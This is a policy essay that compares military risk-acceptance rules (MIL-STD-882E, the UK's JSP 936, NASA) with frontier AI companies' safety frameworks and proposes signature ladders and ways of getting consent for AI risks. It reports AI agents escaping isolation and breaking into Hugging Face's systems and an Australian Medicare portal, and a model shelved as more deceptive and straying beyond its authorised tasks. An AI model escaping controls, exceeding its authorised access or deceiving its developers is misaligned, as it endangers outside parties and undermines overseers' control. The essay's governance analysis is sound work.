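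It is also unclear what the officials lose if they get it wrong. NAVAIR laid much of the blame on the joint program office, an organisation rather than a person. The command did not respond when the Associated Press asked what accountability measures, if any, had followed, though there may have been some in private. The public has not learned who accepted the risk in the procedure's most visible recent failure, which should concern anyone who wants to copy the procedure because it makes a named person answer for the decision.

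Requiring signatures may still do some good. The Osprey had two major reviews because people died in it, and a program that handled its risks well would have had none. Forty-five of the Osprey's 79 assessments were closed, and some of those repairs may have prevented crashes. Engineers may also redesign a part early to avoid having to ask a senior official for a signature, in which case the hazard never reaches the official and there is no refusal to count.

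Measuring the effect of requiring risk acceptance would take similar programs with and without the requirement, but the whole Defense Department has had it for decades. Comparing accident rates before and after 1977, when risk acceptance became central to the standard, would not isolate its effect, because engines, training and navigation also improved. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that the procedure gives people an opportunity to stop, and that whether they use it depends on their knowledge, their budget and who they work for.

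## Who would accept risk in an AI company

A frontier developer has no component acquisition executive, so it has to choose who may accept a risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a procedure for catastrophic risks. None of these procedures clearly assigns smaller risks to junior managers and larger ones to senior managers, which is the main feature of the military system.

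### Who decides now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's frontier safety framework. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy requires a risk report every three to six months, covering all of Anthropic's public models and the riskier ones in internal use. Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans for the models can go ahead.

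The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report after this decision. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) says that the trust exists to protect Anthropic's mission and can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. Both bodies must approve the report if a major reason for going ahead is that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger from other companies' models. This requirement depends on the company's argument rather than the size of the risk, so even a very dangerous model doesn't need their approval if the argument for it doesn't rely on competitors.

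The reports are also scheduled by calendar rather than by launch. Between reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions, but the policy doesn't clearly require a documented risk acceptance before each internal use. Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

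Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research centre GovAI. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who thought unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic now firmly commits to delay only if it has a clear lead or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. The change brings the policy closer to MIL-STD-882E, under which an official can accept any level of risk.

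At OpenAI, staff report on a model's capabilities and safeguards. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision, which includes "accepting any residual risks". The same person appoints the panel's members for one-year terms and may decide without consulting the panel. The board can reverse the decision.

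OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee has a stronger power. Stokel-Walker reports that a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general lets the committee halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. The committee belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls the business.

These arrangements may change when OpenAI finishes rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). No record of a finished replacement had surfaced by early December. Who does the assessing is also disputed. Constantin describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

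Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* leaves decisions to company councils. The February 2025 version gives three examples of these councils, including an AGI Safety Council. The September 2025 version extended safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Neither version identifies a single person who accepts the remaining risk, though Google may have changed the details in 2026.

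### Steps missing from the companies' procedures

| Step | US military | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assesses the risk | Engineers from the contractor and the program | Internal experts | Staff, then the Safety Advisory Group | Internal safety staff |
| Advises | Safety engineers | Colleagues and usually trusted outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | Not clear |
| Accepts Medium and Low risks | Program manager | **Missing** | **Missing** | **Missing** |
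| Accepts Serious risks | Official at the program executive officer's level | **Missing** | **Missing** | **Missing** |
| Accepts High risks | Component acquisition executive | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | CEO or a delegate | A company council |
| Agrees on behalf of those exposed | User representative, for Serious and High risks | **Missing** | **Missing** | **Missing** |
| Can overrule | More senior defense officials | Board and trust, when they must approve; otherwise not clear | Board; its safety committee can halt a release | Not clear |
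| Reaches the board or its equivalent | Serious and High risks, in program reviews | Every approved risk report | Whatever the safety committee requires | Not clear |
| Must come before exposure | Every acceptance | Not clearly required for each internal use | Adequate safeguards: before release for "High" capability, during development for "Critical" | Safety review before some releases and internal deployments |

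The procedures lack lower tiers partly because they cover only the gravest risks. The companies may handle lesser risks in ordinary product reviews, but the procedures don't identify who would sign for something like the agent hazard. Without tiers, the companies also can't let a less senior person sign as a reward to a team that makes its system safer.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's board or its CEO would prevail if they disagreed about releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had not seen any explicit mandate in the company's stock market prospectus for the board to make that decision. The board could presumably delay a launch by replacing the CEO, but that would be a drastic step.

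### Proposals for tiers and escalation

Researchers have proposed filling some of these gaps with methods from banking and corporate auditing. Jonas Schuett's *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023) divides responsibility for risk among three groups. Research and product teams manage the risks they create. A separate risk team advises and challenges them. Internal auditors check the work of both and report to the board. For the agent hazard, the engineers would maintain the gate that blocks unauthorised changes, the risk team would question the assumption that it stops 95% of them, and the auditors would check whether anyone had visited the 40 hospitals.

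In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Schuett argued that internal auditors could give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and give worried staff a place to report their concerns. Schuett also warned that senior managers could capture the auditors. Even good auditors don't replace risk acceptance, because they can tell the board that a CEO ignored a safeguard but can't stop the launch.

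The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) turns similar ideas into duties for developers that sign it, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, including measurable risk tiers and a safety margin. They may develop, sell or use a model only if its risks meet those criteria.

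The Code also tells companies to assign four kinds of responsibility:

- **Oversight** goes to a board committee or an independent body.
- **Ownership** goes to the executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as research.
- **Support and monitoring** goes to an executive who doesn't run those activities.
- **Assurance** goes to somebody like the head of internal audit.

The Code is stricter than MIL-STD-882E on risk acceptance because it requires a limit, but it is easier to satisfy because the developer writes its own criteria.

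Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, before deploying a model, OpenAI documents why the risks are acceptable and when that justification might no longer hold. Military risk acceptances would benefit from stating such conditions too. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees the risks for EU purposes. The framework's section on responsibilities doesn't name an executive independent of research and products, or a head of internal audit, though OpenAI may have appointed both.

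OpenAI's framework has three tiers for loss of control. At the highest, a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control. The tiers describe what a model can do, but at every tier the CEO or a delegate decides whether to approve its use. OpenAI writes that it estimates the probability and severity of loss of control, but the framework contains no figures.

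Other frameworks also contain useful commitments, but they don't match the size of a risk to the rank of the person who accepts it. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, sorts models into a green zone for routine deployment, a yellow zone for controlled deployment and a red zone where work should stop. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the model evaluation organisation METR, lists oversight and conditions for halting development among the features that company policies share.

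The resemblance to MIL-STD-882 seems mostly indirect. OpenAI names the international standard ISO 42001, the US government's AI risk management framework and METR's work as influences, and Schuett's model comes from auditing. Most of the work that cites MIL-STD-882 directly, including the adapted tables for Codex, comes from Khlaaf.

### Approval of military AI in Britain

The closest existing match is the UK MoD's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which requires a risk rating for each use of AI, based on impact and likelihood. The rating determines who must approve the project. The riskiest projects may go to ministers, even when their cost alone would not require it. The directive refers to British safety standards, such as Def Stan 00-056, and not to MIL-STD-882E.

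Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and send the ministry an annual statement, backed by evidence that auditors can check. When an AI system moves from development to operational use, the receiving organisation's officer must "understand and accept" the risk of using it. An AI company could do the same when researchers hand a model to the product team.

The UK MoD rule covers ethical risks, including psychological harm and discrimination, as well as accidents. Its weakness is that it bases the level of approval on the risk that would remain if every safeguard were in place and working as intended. A team with an impressive but untested monitor could therefore avoid needing a minister's approval. MIL-STD-882E is safer here because it requires engineers to verify the safeguards before an official accepts the remaining risk.

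A British minister also gains nothing from a supplier's sales, and the same is true of the American officials who accept risk. A company cannot set up such an arrangement using only its own executives.

### When the person who signs also profits

A CEO usually gains from a release through shares, pay or reputation. Taking the company public can add to the pressure to release. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said that the demand for profits would test the company's commitment to its mission.

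One might hope that this doesn't matter for extinction, because the CEO would die too. Suppose that the invented company would lose $900 million in profit by delaying its successor model for three months, and that its CEO owns 2% of the company. The delay would cost the CEO $18 million. Suppose also that skipping the delay adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction. US regulators commonly value preventing one expected death at very roughly $13 million, so the CEO's own share of the danger comes to:

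$13,000,000 × 1/10,000 = $1,300

By the same method, the danger to all 8 billion people comes to about $10 trillion. Hardly anyone thinks about death this way, and most CEOs care about other people. Still, a selfish CEO would launch, and so would a decent one who had persuaded themselves that the chance was closer to one in a billion. The incentives are better for the agent hazard, because bereaved families can sue and hospitals can cancel their contracts.

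Companies sometimes decide not to release a model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

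This is good evidence that people inside a company can refuse a risk before the public is exposed to it. It is weaker evidence that they would refuse if the company stood to lose a lot, since a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Refusing to release a model also doesn't settle whether staff may keep using it.

An earlier incident shows why internal use matters. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how OpenAI models with reduced safeguards, during tests of their hacking abilities, got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. According to Constantin, OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI made this monitoring compulsory for its most capable training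 runs only after the break-in, accepting an increase of about 20% in the computing cost.

The person who signs also depends on staff willing to report bad news. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation found that they had broken its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job. The three also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had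 discouraged open disagreement.

The public can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company needs rules about secrets, and a researcher could break them for good or bad reasons. But colleagues who believe the researchers' version may lower their risk ratings, even if it is false. The staff who estimate risks therefore need a boss whom the CEO can't dismiss unilaterally.

### Who should set the threshold

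Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, object to more than the profit motive. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that AI technologists shouldn't decide how much risk is tolerable at all. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on how people value the benefits and the harms, which engineering can't settle.
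2. In a democracy, the public should settle such questions through elected representatives and regulators.
3. AI companies are neither elected nor disinterested.
4. So their experts may estimate risks, but others should set the limits.

Khlaaf and West draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that a technologist's role in a democratic society ends with measuring the risk, and that letting experts decide whether to accept it was a sign of autocracy. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life.

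That number shows why the limit has to suit the technology. Before the company adds its safeguards, the agent kills 7.3 of 10 million hospital patients a year, or 0.73 per million, which is far below Starr's limit. Legislators might still reject it because tidier hard disks are worth much less than electricity. A 1 in 10,000 annual chance of extinction would just meet the limit for each person, but it amounts to 800,000 expected deaths a year. A sensible rule would therefore also limit the chance of many people dying at once. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* notes that democratic governments use both kinds of limit, although it treats existential risk from AI as speculative.

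The argument's first two premises are hard to dispute. But no government has set such a limit for advanced AI, so a company that builds a model has to decide whether to use it. Khlaaf and West could reply that the company should wait. Waiting would be reasonable for weapons and hospitals, but it would require a rule that also applied to competitors.

Adopting MIL-STD-882E wouldn't by itself meet their objection. They cite the standard in a footnote as defining thresholds for acceptable risk, but the standard contains none. Its advantage is that the officials who accept risk under it answer to an elected government. In the military departments, the component acquisition executives are assistant secretaries whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms.

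### Inside or outside the company

There are good reasons to keep some authority to accept risk inside the company. Its staff know the model best, can run a new test the same day, and can act quickly if a model starts misbehaving overnight. If the CEO signs, it is also clear who is responsible. Outside approval can blur this, because the company may point to the regulator's approval while the regulator may say that the company withheld evidence.

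These are stronger reasons for having insiders assess risks and stop launches than for letting insiders alone approve a launch. It is probably best to let people at several levels stop a launch, but to require someone outside the company to sign off before it exposes the public to the worst risks.

Directors or trustees without shares are the easiest outsiders to find. Anthropic (2026) describes its trustees as independent of management and investors, with no equity in the company. But its founders helped choose the first trustees, and the trust doesn't approve most risk reports. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, points out that outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms only if they hold at least 10% of certain votes for at least a year. At OpenAI, many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, though the safety committee's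 chair does not.

An independent reviewer would bring more technical knowledge. Anthropic already commits to outside review of any report that covers a model past its threshold for automated AI research and whose public version leaves out important evidence. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewer. However, they normally get the report after the CEO has approved it and have 30 days to comment. They can't stop the company, though their comments may embarrass it.

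A government regulator is the only option that could bind every developer, which matters because refusing one company's model may not make the world much safer if a less careful competitor releases a similar one a month later. Anthropic thinks the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably to have third parties judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. OpenAI wants stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment, a more modest request because an evaluator may have no power to refuse one.

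A regulator would need staff who understand the models and can decide within weeks, and companies would lobby it. Politicians may want their own country's developers to win. But military officials face pressure to field new weapons too, and few people conclude from this that the manufacturers should accept the risk instead.

### A ladder for the invented company

The invented company could start with the ladder below. It includes the extra severity category above Catastrophic, for outcomes with more than 50 deaths or a permanent loss of human control. The company would also need agreement from the people exposed.

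| Risk | Who accepts it | Who must first endorse the estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low or Medium | Head of the product | Safety engineer from outside the product team | Log entry and test results |
| Serious | Executive in charge of several products | Head of safety | The same, with proof that each safeguard works |
| High | CEO | Head of safety, who also informs the board's safety committee before the launch | Safety case, with any objections attached |
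| Any risk in the extra category, however unlikely | CEO and an outside signatory, who must both agree | Head of safety and independent reviewers | Safety case that the reviewers have tried to break |

Only the board's safety committee could dismiss the head of safety, and the committee's members would own no shares in the company. Nobody who accepts a risk could lower its rating. Until a regulator exists, the committee could act as the outside signatory, though this would be a compromise.

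The signatures must come before particular events. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. For the invented company, internal use includes testing, because a model can escape during a test. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* would require structured safety documentation even earlier, before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

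| Event | Agent hazard | Extinction entry for the successor |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | No signature, if the agent can't reach any hospital's systems | CEO and outside signatory, on the evidence of staged escape attempts, the monitors' success rate and a shutdown drill |
| Limited release | Executive in charge of several products, for ten hospitals over three months, after an audit of each hospital's list of clinical systems | The same two people, with new evidence on what customers' tools would let the successor do |
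| General release | CEO, for 500 hospitals over a year, with the results of the limited release | The same two people, with evidence on theft, misuse and whether the company could still withdraw the model |

For the agent, the limited release is a Serious risk. With the gate and the backup doses in place, the company expects 0.0365 fatal mishaps a year across 500 hospitals, so for ten hospitals over three months it expects:

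0.0365 × 10/500 × 3/12 ≈ 0.00018

This assumes the company has finished an approved substitute for analyzing the model's design and code. Otherwise the software rules make the risk High, and the CEO has to sign for the limited release as well.

A clean trial would prove very little about the failure rate, because the expected number of unauthorised changes the agent would attempt is only about 0.37. It would most likely attempt none, so the trial could be clean even if the gate were useless. The trial is still worth running because it may reveal databases missing from the lists or wards that can't find their backup doses. The company also shouldn't be able to reach all 500 hospitals through fifty small trials, each approved at a junior level, because together those trials would have 0.009 expected fatal mishaps, which is a High risk.

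The head of the product could accept the risk in the successor's milder entry, in which staff find and delete an escaped copy. That signature would cover only the milder outcome, so the successor would stay switched off until the CEO and the outside signatory had accepted the risk in the extinction entry.

The outside signatory might well refuse, since nobody can yet show that the successor won't escape. The CEO could argue that the successor will help researchers make later models safer, or that rivals will build one anyway. The signatory should ask for evidence of both claims, and could agree to a more limited use, such as a month on machines with no outside connection.

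The company also has to be able to afford a delay if someone refuses to accept the risk. Sharma suggests asking the chief financial officer to model a 90-day delay before anyone approves a launch, and recording who overrode any pause, and why, before the release goes ahead. Both steps would take little effort. If a 90-day delay would bankrupt the company, the board should know before it promises customers a date.

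A software company can also enforce signatures in a way the military couldn't with the Osprey. It could configure its servers to run a model only if the log contains a valid acceptance for that version and use. An administrator with enough access could bypass this check, but would have to do so deliberately and leave a record.

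## Getting agreement from those exposed to the risk

Military officials who accept risks rarely fly the aircraft or load the weapons themselves. The Department of Defense therefore requires a user representative's formal agreement, termed "concurrence" in the standard, before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk.

Forbes explained in *ESOH Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2014), an Air Force briefing on safety, health and environmental risks, that the people who operate and maintain a system face the danger, not the people who buy it. The department wanted users to be able to block a risk they found unacceptable.

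### Who the user representative is

The representative depends on the event. When a system enters operational use (fielding), the representative is the command or agency the department formally designated through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), its process for deciding what new equipment the forces need. For a test, the representative is the command or agency responsible for the people, equipment and environment exposed to the risk. A new transport aircraft might therefore have one representative during testing and another when it enters service.

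In both cases, the representative must be equal in rank to the official accepting the risk. The standard gives no reason, but a captain would find it hard to refuse an assistant secretary and couldn't order a whole command to do without the equipment.

Forbes recommends that when several services share a system, each supply its own representative, and that all of them agree before the lead service accepts a Serious or High risk. On the Osprey, this would give the Air Force a veto over risks that a Navy official wants to accept. But a veto does little to protect people who don't know about the danger, and the program office didn't share its earlier gearbox assessments with the crews.

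### What happens after a refusal

If the representative refuses, the test or fielding should not go ahead. The program has to reduce the risk and ask again. If the system is already in service, the Air Force has to ground it until the risk is lower.

As an exception, a commander can always assume the operational risk of a mission-critical event, so a unit under fire might use a vehicle that the representative has refused. That is reasonable in a war, but a company with the same exception would probably treat every launch as critical because of constant pressure from competitors. The company should limit the exception to cases where stopping would itself endanger people, such as switching off the agent halfway through a database repair.

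The timing of the request matters as much as the right to refuse. Until 2007, officials accepted only the risk that remained after engineers had finished the planned fixes, often just before or after fielding. By then, they had little choice but to agree, and people had died in test aircraft that lacked some of their planned safeguards and in combat vehicles awaiting changes to prevent rollovers. A March 2007 policy memo required officials to accept the risk before any exposure to it. The department was drafting the concurrence rule at around the same time, according to a 2006 briefing for the NDIA. An AI developer repeats the Pentagon's earlier mistake if it consults outsiders only before a public release, after months of internal use.

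### The end of JCIDS

On 7 November 2025, the department ordered the abolition of JCIDS. The memo, *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (Office of the Secretary of War, 2025), gave the Joint Staff 120 days, until 7 March 2026, to rescind the JCIDS instructions and manuals. Edition E was still current in June 2026, so its definition of the user representative for a fielding seems to depend on a process that the department has decided to end.

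The memo doesn't mention user representatives. It makes each service responsible for its own requirements, so the services will presumably designate the representatives too, and commands that already have the role will probably keep it. The definition for tests doesn't refer to JCIDS, so it is unaffected. This omission matters most for new programs, where a manager in a hurry could pick a convenient representative or argue that nobody holds the position. An AI company that copies the rule should write the appointment process into it.

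### Crews and civilians

The user representative is a command, and nobody has to ask the pilot or the mechanic to agree to the risk. A general who commands the crews has more reason to protect them than a manufacturer does, but also needs aircraft to carry out missions. Air Mobility Command refused the risk from the KC-46's cargo locks, but it gave up fairly little by refusing. American service members are volunteers, but agreeing to join the Marines isn't the same as agreeing to fly with a particular defective gear.

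Engineers must consider the public when they list hazards, but nobody represents civilians when an official accepts the risk. Change 1 added civilian harm to the examples of requirements a program should identify, but Hales lists no amendment to the role of the user representative. A program might therefore have to design a missile that can abort after launch, while the people under its flight path have no say in whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

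*Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) describes "civilian environment teams" that help planners understand how an attack might affect the population and services such as water and electricity. These teams could make an official better informed, but they work for the military and cannot veto the acceptance of a system's risks.

### NASA's rule on consent

NASA's rule is broader than the military's because it covers any risk to humans, not only the higher risk levels. *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022) requires the official spokespersons of the people taking the risk, such as astronauts or pilots, to formally consent on their behalf. The supervisors of those people must also consent. The military combines the roles of spokesperson and supervisor in its user representative.

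NASA also has its Administrator consent to risk on behalf of the general public, such as people who live where rocket debris might fall. The Administrator runs the agency that wants to launch, but is at least a public official whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. If an AI company copied this part of the rule, its CEO would be consenting to a risk on behalf of everyone else.

Both systems suggest that for agreement to be meaningful, the representative should speak for the people exposed, be informed about the risk, be asked beforehand and be able to refuse.

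### Who could agree to the agent hazard

The customer is the easiest party for the company to ask, but it may be a contractor that runs the computers of several hospitals rather than a hospital. The contractor understands software and can decline to buy the agent, but it doesn't treat patients, and it profits if the agent replaces some of its staff.

The hospital is a better choice. Its head of clinical safety knows which databases the wards rely on and can refuse the agent before anyone installs it. The hospital also has a duty to its patients and may have to pay if one dies. But it saves money by using the agent, much as a military command benefits from a new aircraft.

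The patients bear the risk of death, but the company can't realistically ask all 10 million of them each year for their agreement, and some arrive unconscious. A hospital also couldn't honour one patient's refusal, because all its patients depend on the same drug database. That patient would have to go to another hospital, which isn't an option for somebody in an ambulance.

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they test emergency treatments on people who can't respond. US rules allow some of these trials without each patient's consent, but an independent ethics board must approve the trial, and the researchers must first consult representatives of the community and announce their plans publicly. The company could borrow this approach by having the 500 hospitals elect one hospital chief executive, equal in rank to the company's CEO, and requiring a panel of patients to endorse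 the decision. Each hospital could still refuse to use the agent.

The panel would need to see the log entry, including the rejected measures and the doctors' guess about how many changes would kill a patient, not just a page of reassurance from the sales team.

### The Medicare portal

An AI agent can also endanger people whose organisations never agreed to use it. In June 2026, OpenAI assigned medical spending research to an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

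The agent read parts of the portal's internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Creating the file was an unauthorised change to a health agency's computer, though hospital wards don't depend on a statistics portal to treat patients.

| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
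| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach, after reviewing old test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, notice the email |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness in the portal |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

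Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). According to *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the company said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account. OpenAI now says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

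Nobody had asked the Australian government beforehand, so it had no chance to refuse. But OpenAI probably couldn't have known to ask Services Australia in particular, since nobody had told the agent to break into the portal. An agent with live internet access can put anyone who runs a connected computer at risk, and a developer can't list them all in advance. The developer can either test the agent without a live connection, which removes most of the exposure, or get agreement from someone who represents the public.

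A designated contact in each government would speed up warnings. About four weeks of the 12-week delay came after OpenAI had documented the breach, and the news then took another nine days to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office. But a prompt warning is not consent. Even if OpenAI had telephoned the next morning, Australia would have learned about the risk only after the agent had broken in.

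### Consent when nobody can leave

The loss-of-control hazard exposes everyone. A patient can sometimes choose another hospital and a pilot can eventually leave the Air Force, but nobody can avoid exposure to the successor. Philosophers have proposed several ways someone might still consent to such a risk.

- **Actual consent:** the person has agreed. This is the clearest case, but it requires a real chance to say no. In 1748 David Hume mocked the idea that people consent to their government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man whom others had carried aboard a ship while he slept, and who could leave only by jumping into the sea. By the same reasoning, people don't consent to the risk of extinction from AI by continuing to live on Earth, or even by using a chatbot.
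- **Hypothetical consent:** the person would have agreed if they had been informed and reasonable.
- **Representative consent:** someone with the authority to decide for the person has agreed.

Hypothetical consent works fairly well for the agent hazard. With the gate and the backup doses in place, the company expects 0.0365 deaths among 10 million patients a year, or about one in 270 million admissions. If preventing one expected death is worth $13 million, the risk to each patient is worth less than five cents:

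$13,000,000 × 0.0365/10,000,000 ≈ $0.05

A sensible patient would probably agree if the agent saved the hospital a dollar per admission and the hospital spent it on nurses. Without the safeguards, the figure would be about $9.50, and the same patient should refuse. The patient should also refuse if the hospital's owners keep the whole dollar.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract isn't a contract. Surgeons may operate on an unconscious accident victim because the victim would have agreed, but they may not use that justification when the patient is awake and can be asked. Hypothetical consent can show that a risk is reasonable, but it doesn't replace asking people when that is possible.

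People's hypothetical answers would also differ for extinction. Suppose the successor adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction but might help cure diseases. Someone with a fatal illness might accept that risk if the successor improved their own chance of survival by one percentage point, 100 times the added risk. A healthy person with young children might refuse. Both answers are reasonable, so a company that appeals to what "a reasonable person" would accept can pick the person who gives the answer it wants.

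### If everyone had a veto

Actual consent from every person exposed would avoid these problems, but there is a strong objection to requiring it:

1. Nearly every activity puts other people at some risk. Someone who drives to work might hit a pedestrian.
2. If everyone exposed had to agree, a single refusal would stop the activity.
3. With enough people exposed, somebody will almost always refuse.
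4. So the requirement would forbid nearly everything, including ambulances, which make most people safer.

If only one person in a million objected to the successor, that would still be 8,000 people worldwide. Stopping the successor also harms patients if it would have helped to cure their disease, and they didn't agree to wait. A universal veto always favours the status quo, so it isn't neutral.

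The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a less demanding rule in 2003. Under it, everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but others may override that right if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly qualifies because most pedestrians also benefit from vehicles, legislators set speed limits, and insurance usually compensates the injured. The agent could qualify too if patients share the savings.

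The risk that the successor causes extinction is much harder to fit into such a system. Nobody would be left to compensate, no legislature has set a limit on the risk, and the company's owners would receive a large share of the profits while everyone shares the danger. Cheap medicine from the successor might benefit nearly everybody, as its defenders could argue, but so far that is a prediction by people who want to build it, and nothing obliges them to share the benefits.

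The objection rules out giving each individual a veto, but it doesn't show that a company may decide alone. People already accept many collective risks through representatives, whom they can question and replace. Such representation seems the most promising form of consent for the loss-of-control hazard, but it is incomplete because the US Congress represents about 4% of the world's population, and children and future generations can't vote anywhere.

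### Who could speak for everyone

Here is how five candidates would do on the extinction entry for the successor.

| Candidate | Speaks for the exposed? | Informed? | Asked beforehand? | Can refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National government | Its own citizens, if they elected it | Yes, if developers share their evidence | Only if a law or agreement requires it | Yes, if it has the legal power |
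| Regulator | Indirectly, through the law it enforces | Yes, with enough specialists | Yes, under a licensing system | Yes, under a licensing system |
| Elected legislature | Its voters | Partly | It can set rules in advance but can't easily judge each model | Yes, by passing a law |
| Citizens' assembly | A cross-section of the public, though nobody elected it | Yes, after some weeks of study | If someone convenes it in time | Usually not |
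| Insurer | No, it serves its owners | It has a financial reason to be | Yes, before cover starts | It can refuse cover but can't usually forbid the activity |

A national government has much the same conflict as a military command. It is responsible for the people exposed to the risk, but it may also want the most capable AI for its economy or its armed forces. A regulator with a narrower job would be easier to protect from that pressure, though the government usually appoints the regulator's leaders.

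A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen largely by lottery, who hear evidence and discuss a question before making recommendations. Ireland's assembly on abortion recommended changing the constitution, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. After deliberating, an assembly could advise on how much extinction risk people would tolerate, and for what benefits. It would be less suited to judging whether a particular monitor works, and a government could ignore its advice.

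Insurers would be much more useful for the agent hazard than for extinction. If each death cost $13 million in damages, the expected bill would be about $95 million a year without safeguards and under $500,000 with them. An insurer would have a good reason to inspect the gate, and a hospital could refuse to use an uninsured agent. But nobody could file a claim after extinction, so it would cost the insurer no more than any other bankruptcy. The insurer could therefore offer cheap cover for extinction and have no reason to prevent it.

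No candidate meets all four conditions alone, but several could meet them together. A legislature could set the limit after hearing from a citizens' assembly, and a regulator could apply it by giving or withholding concurrence for each model. Foreigners would still have no say unless governments agreed to recognise one another's refusals. That would be difficult because each government would be giving other countries a veto over its own industry.

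### Asking a court to refuse

On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups tried to refuse the risk by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The groups were Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, as Public Citizen announced in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026).

The groups' court filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), opens with the July escape of OpenAI's agents and cites the Medicare breach as one of several other attacks that AI agents made without human control. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the groups want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models, and that they quote the companies' own executives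 on the danger. The practices the groups call unlawful include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. A day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded.

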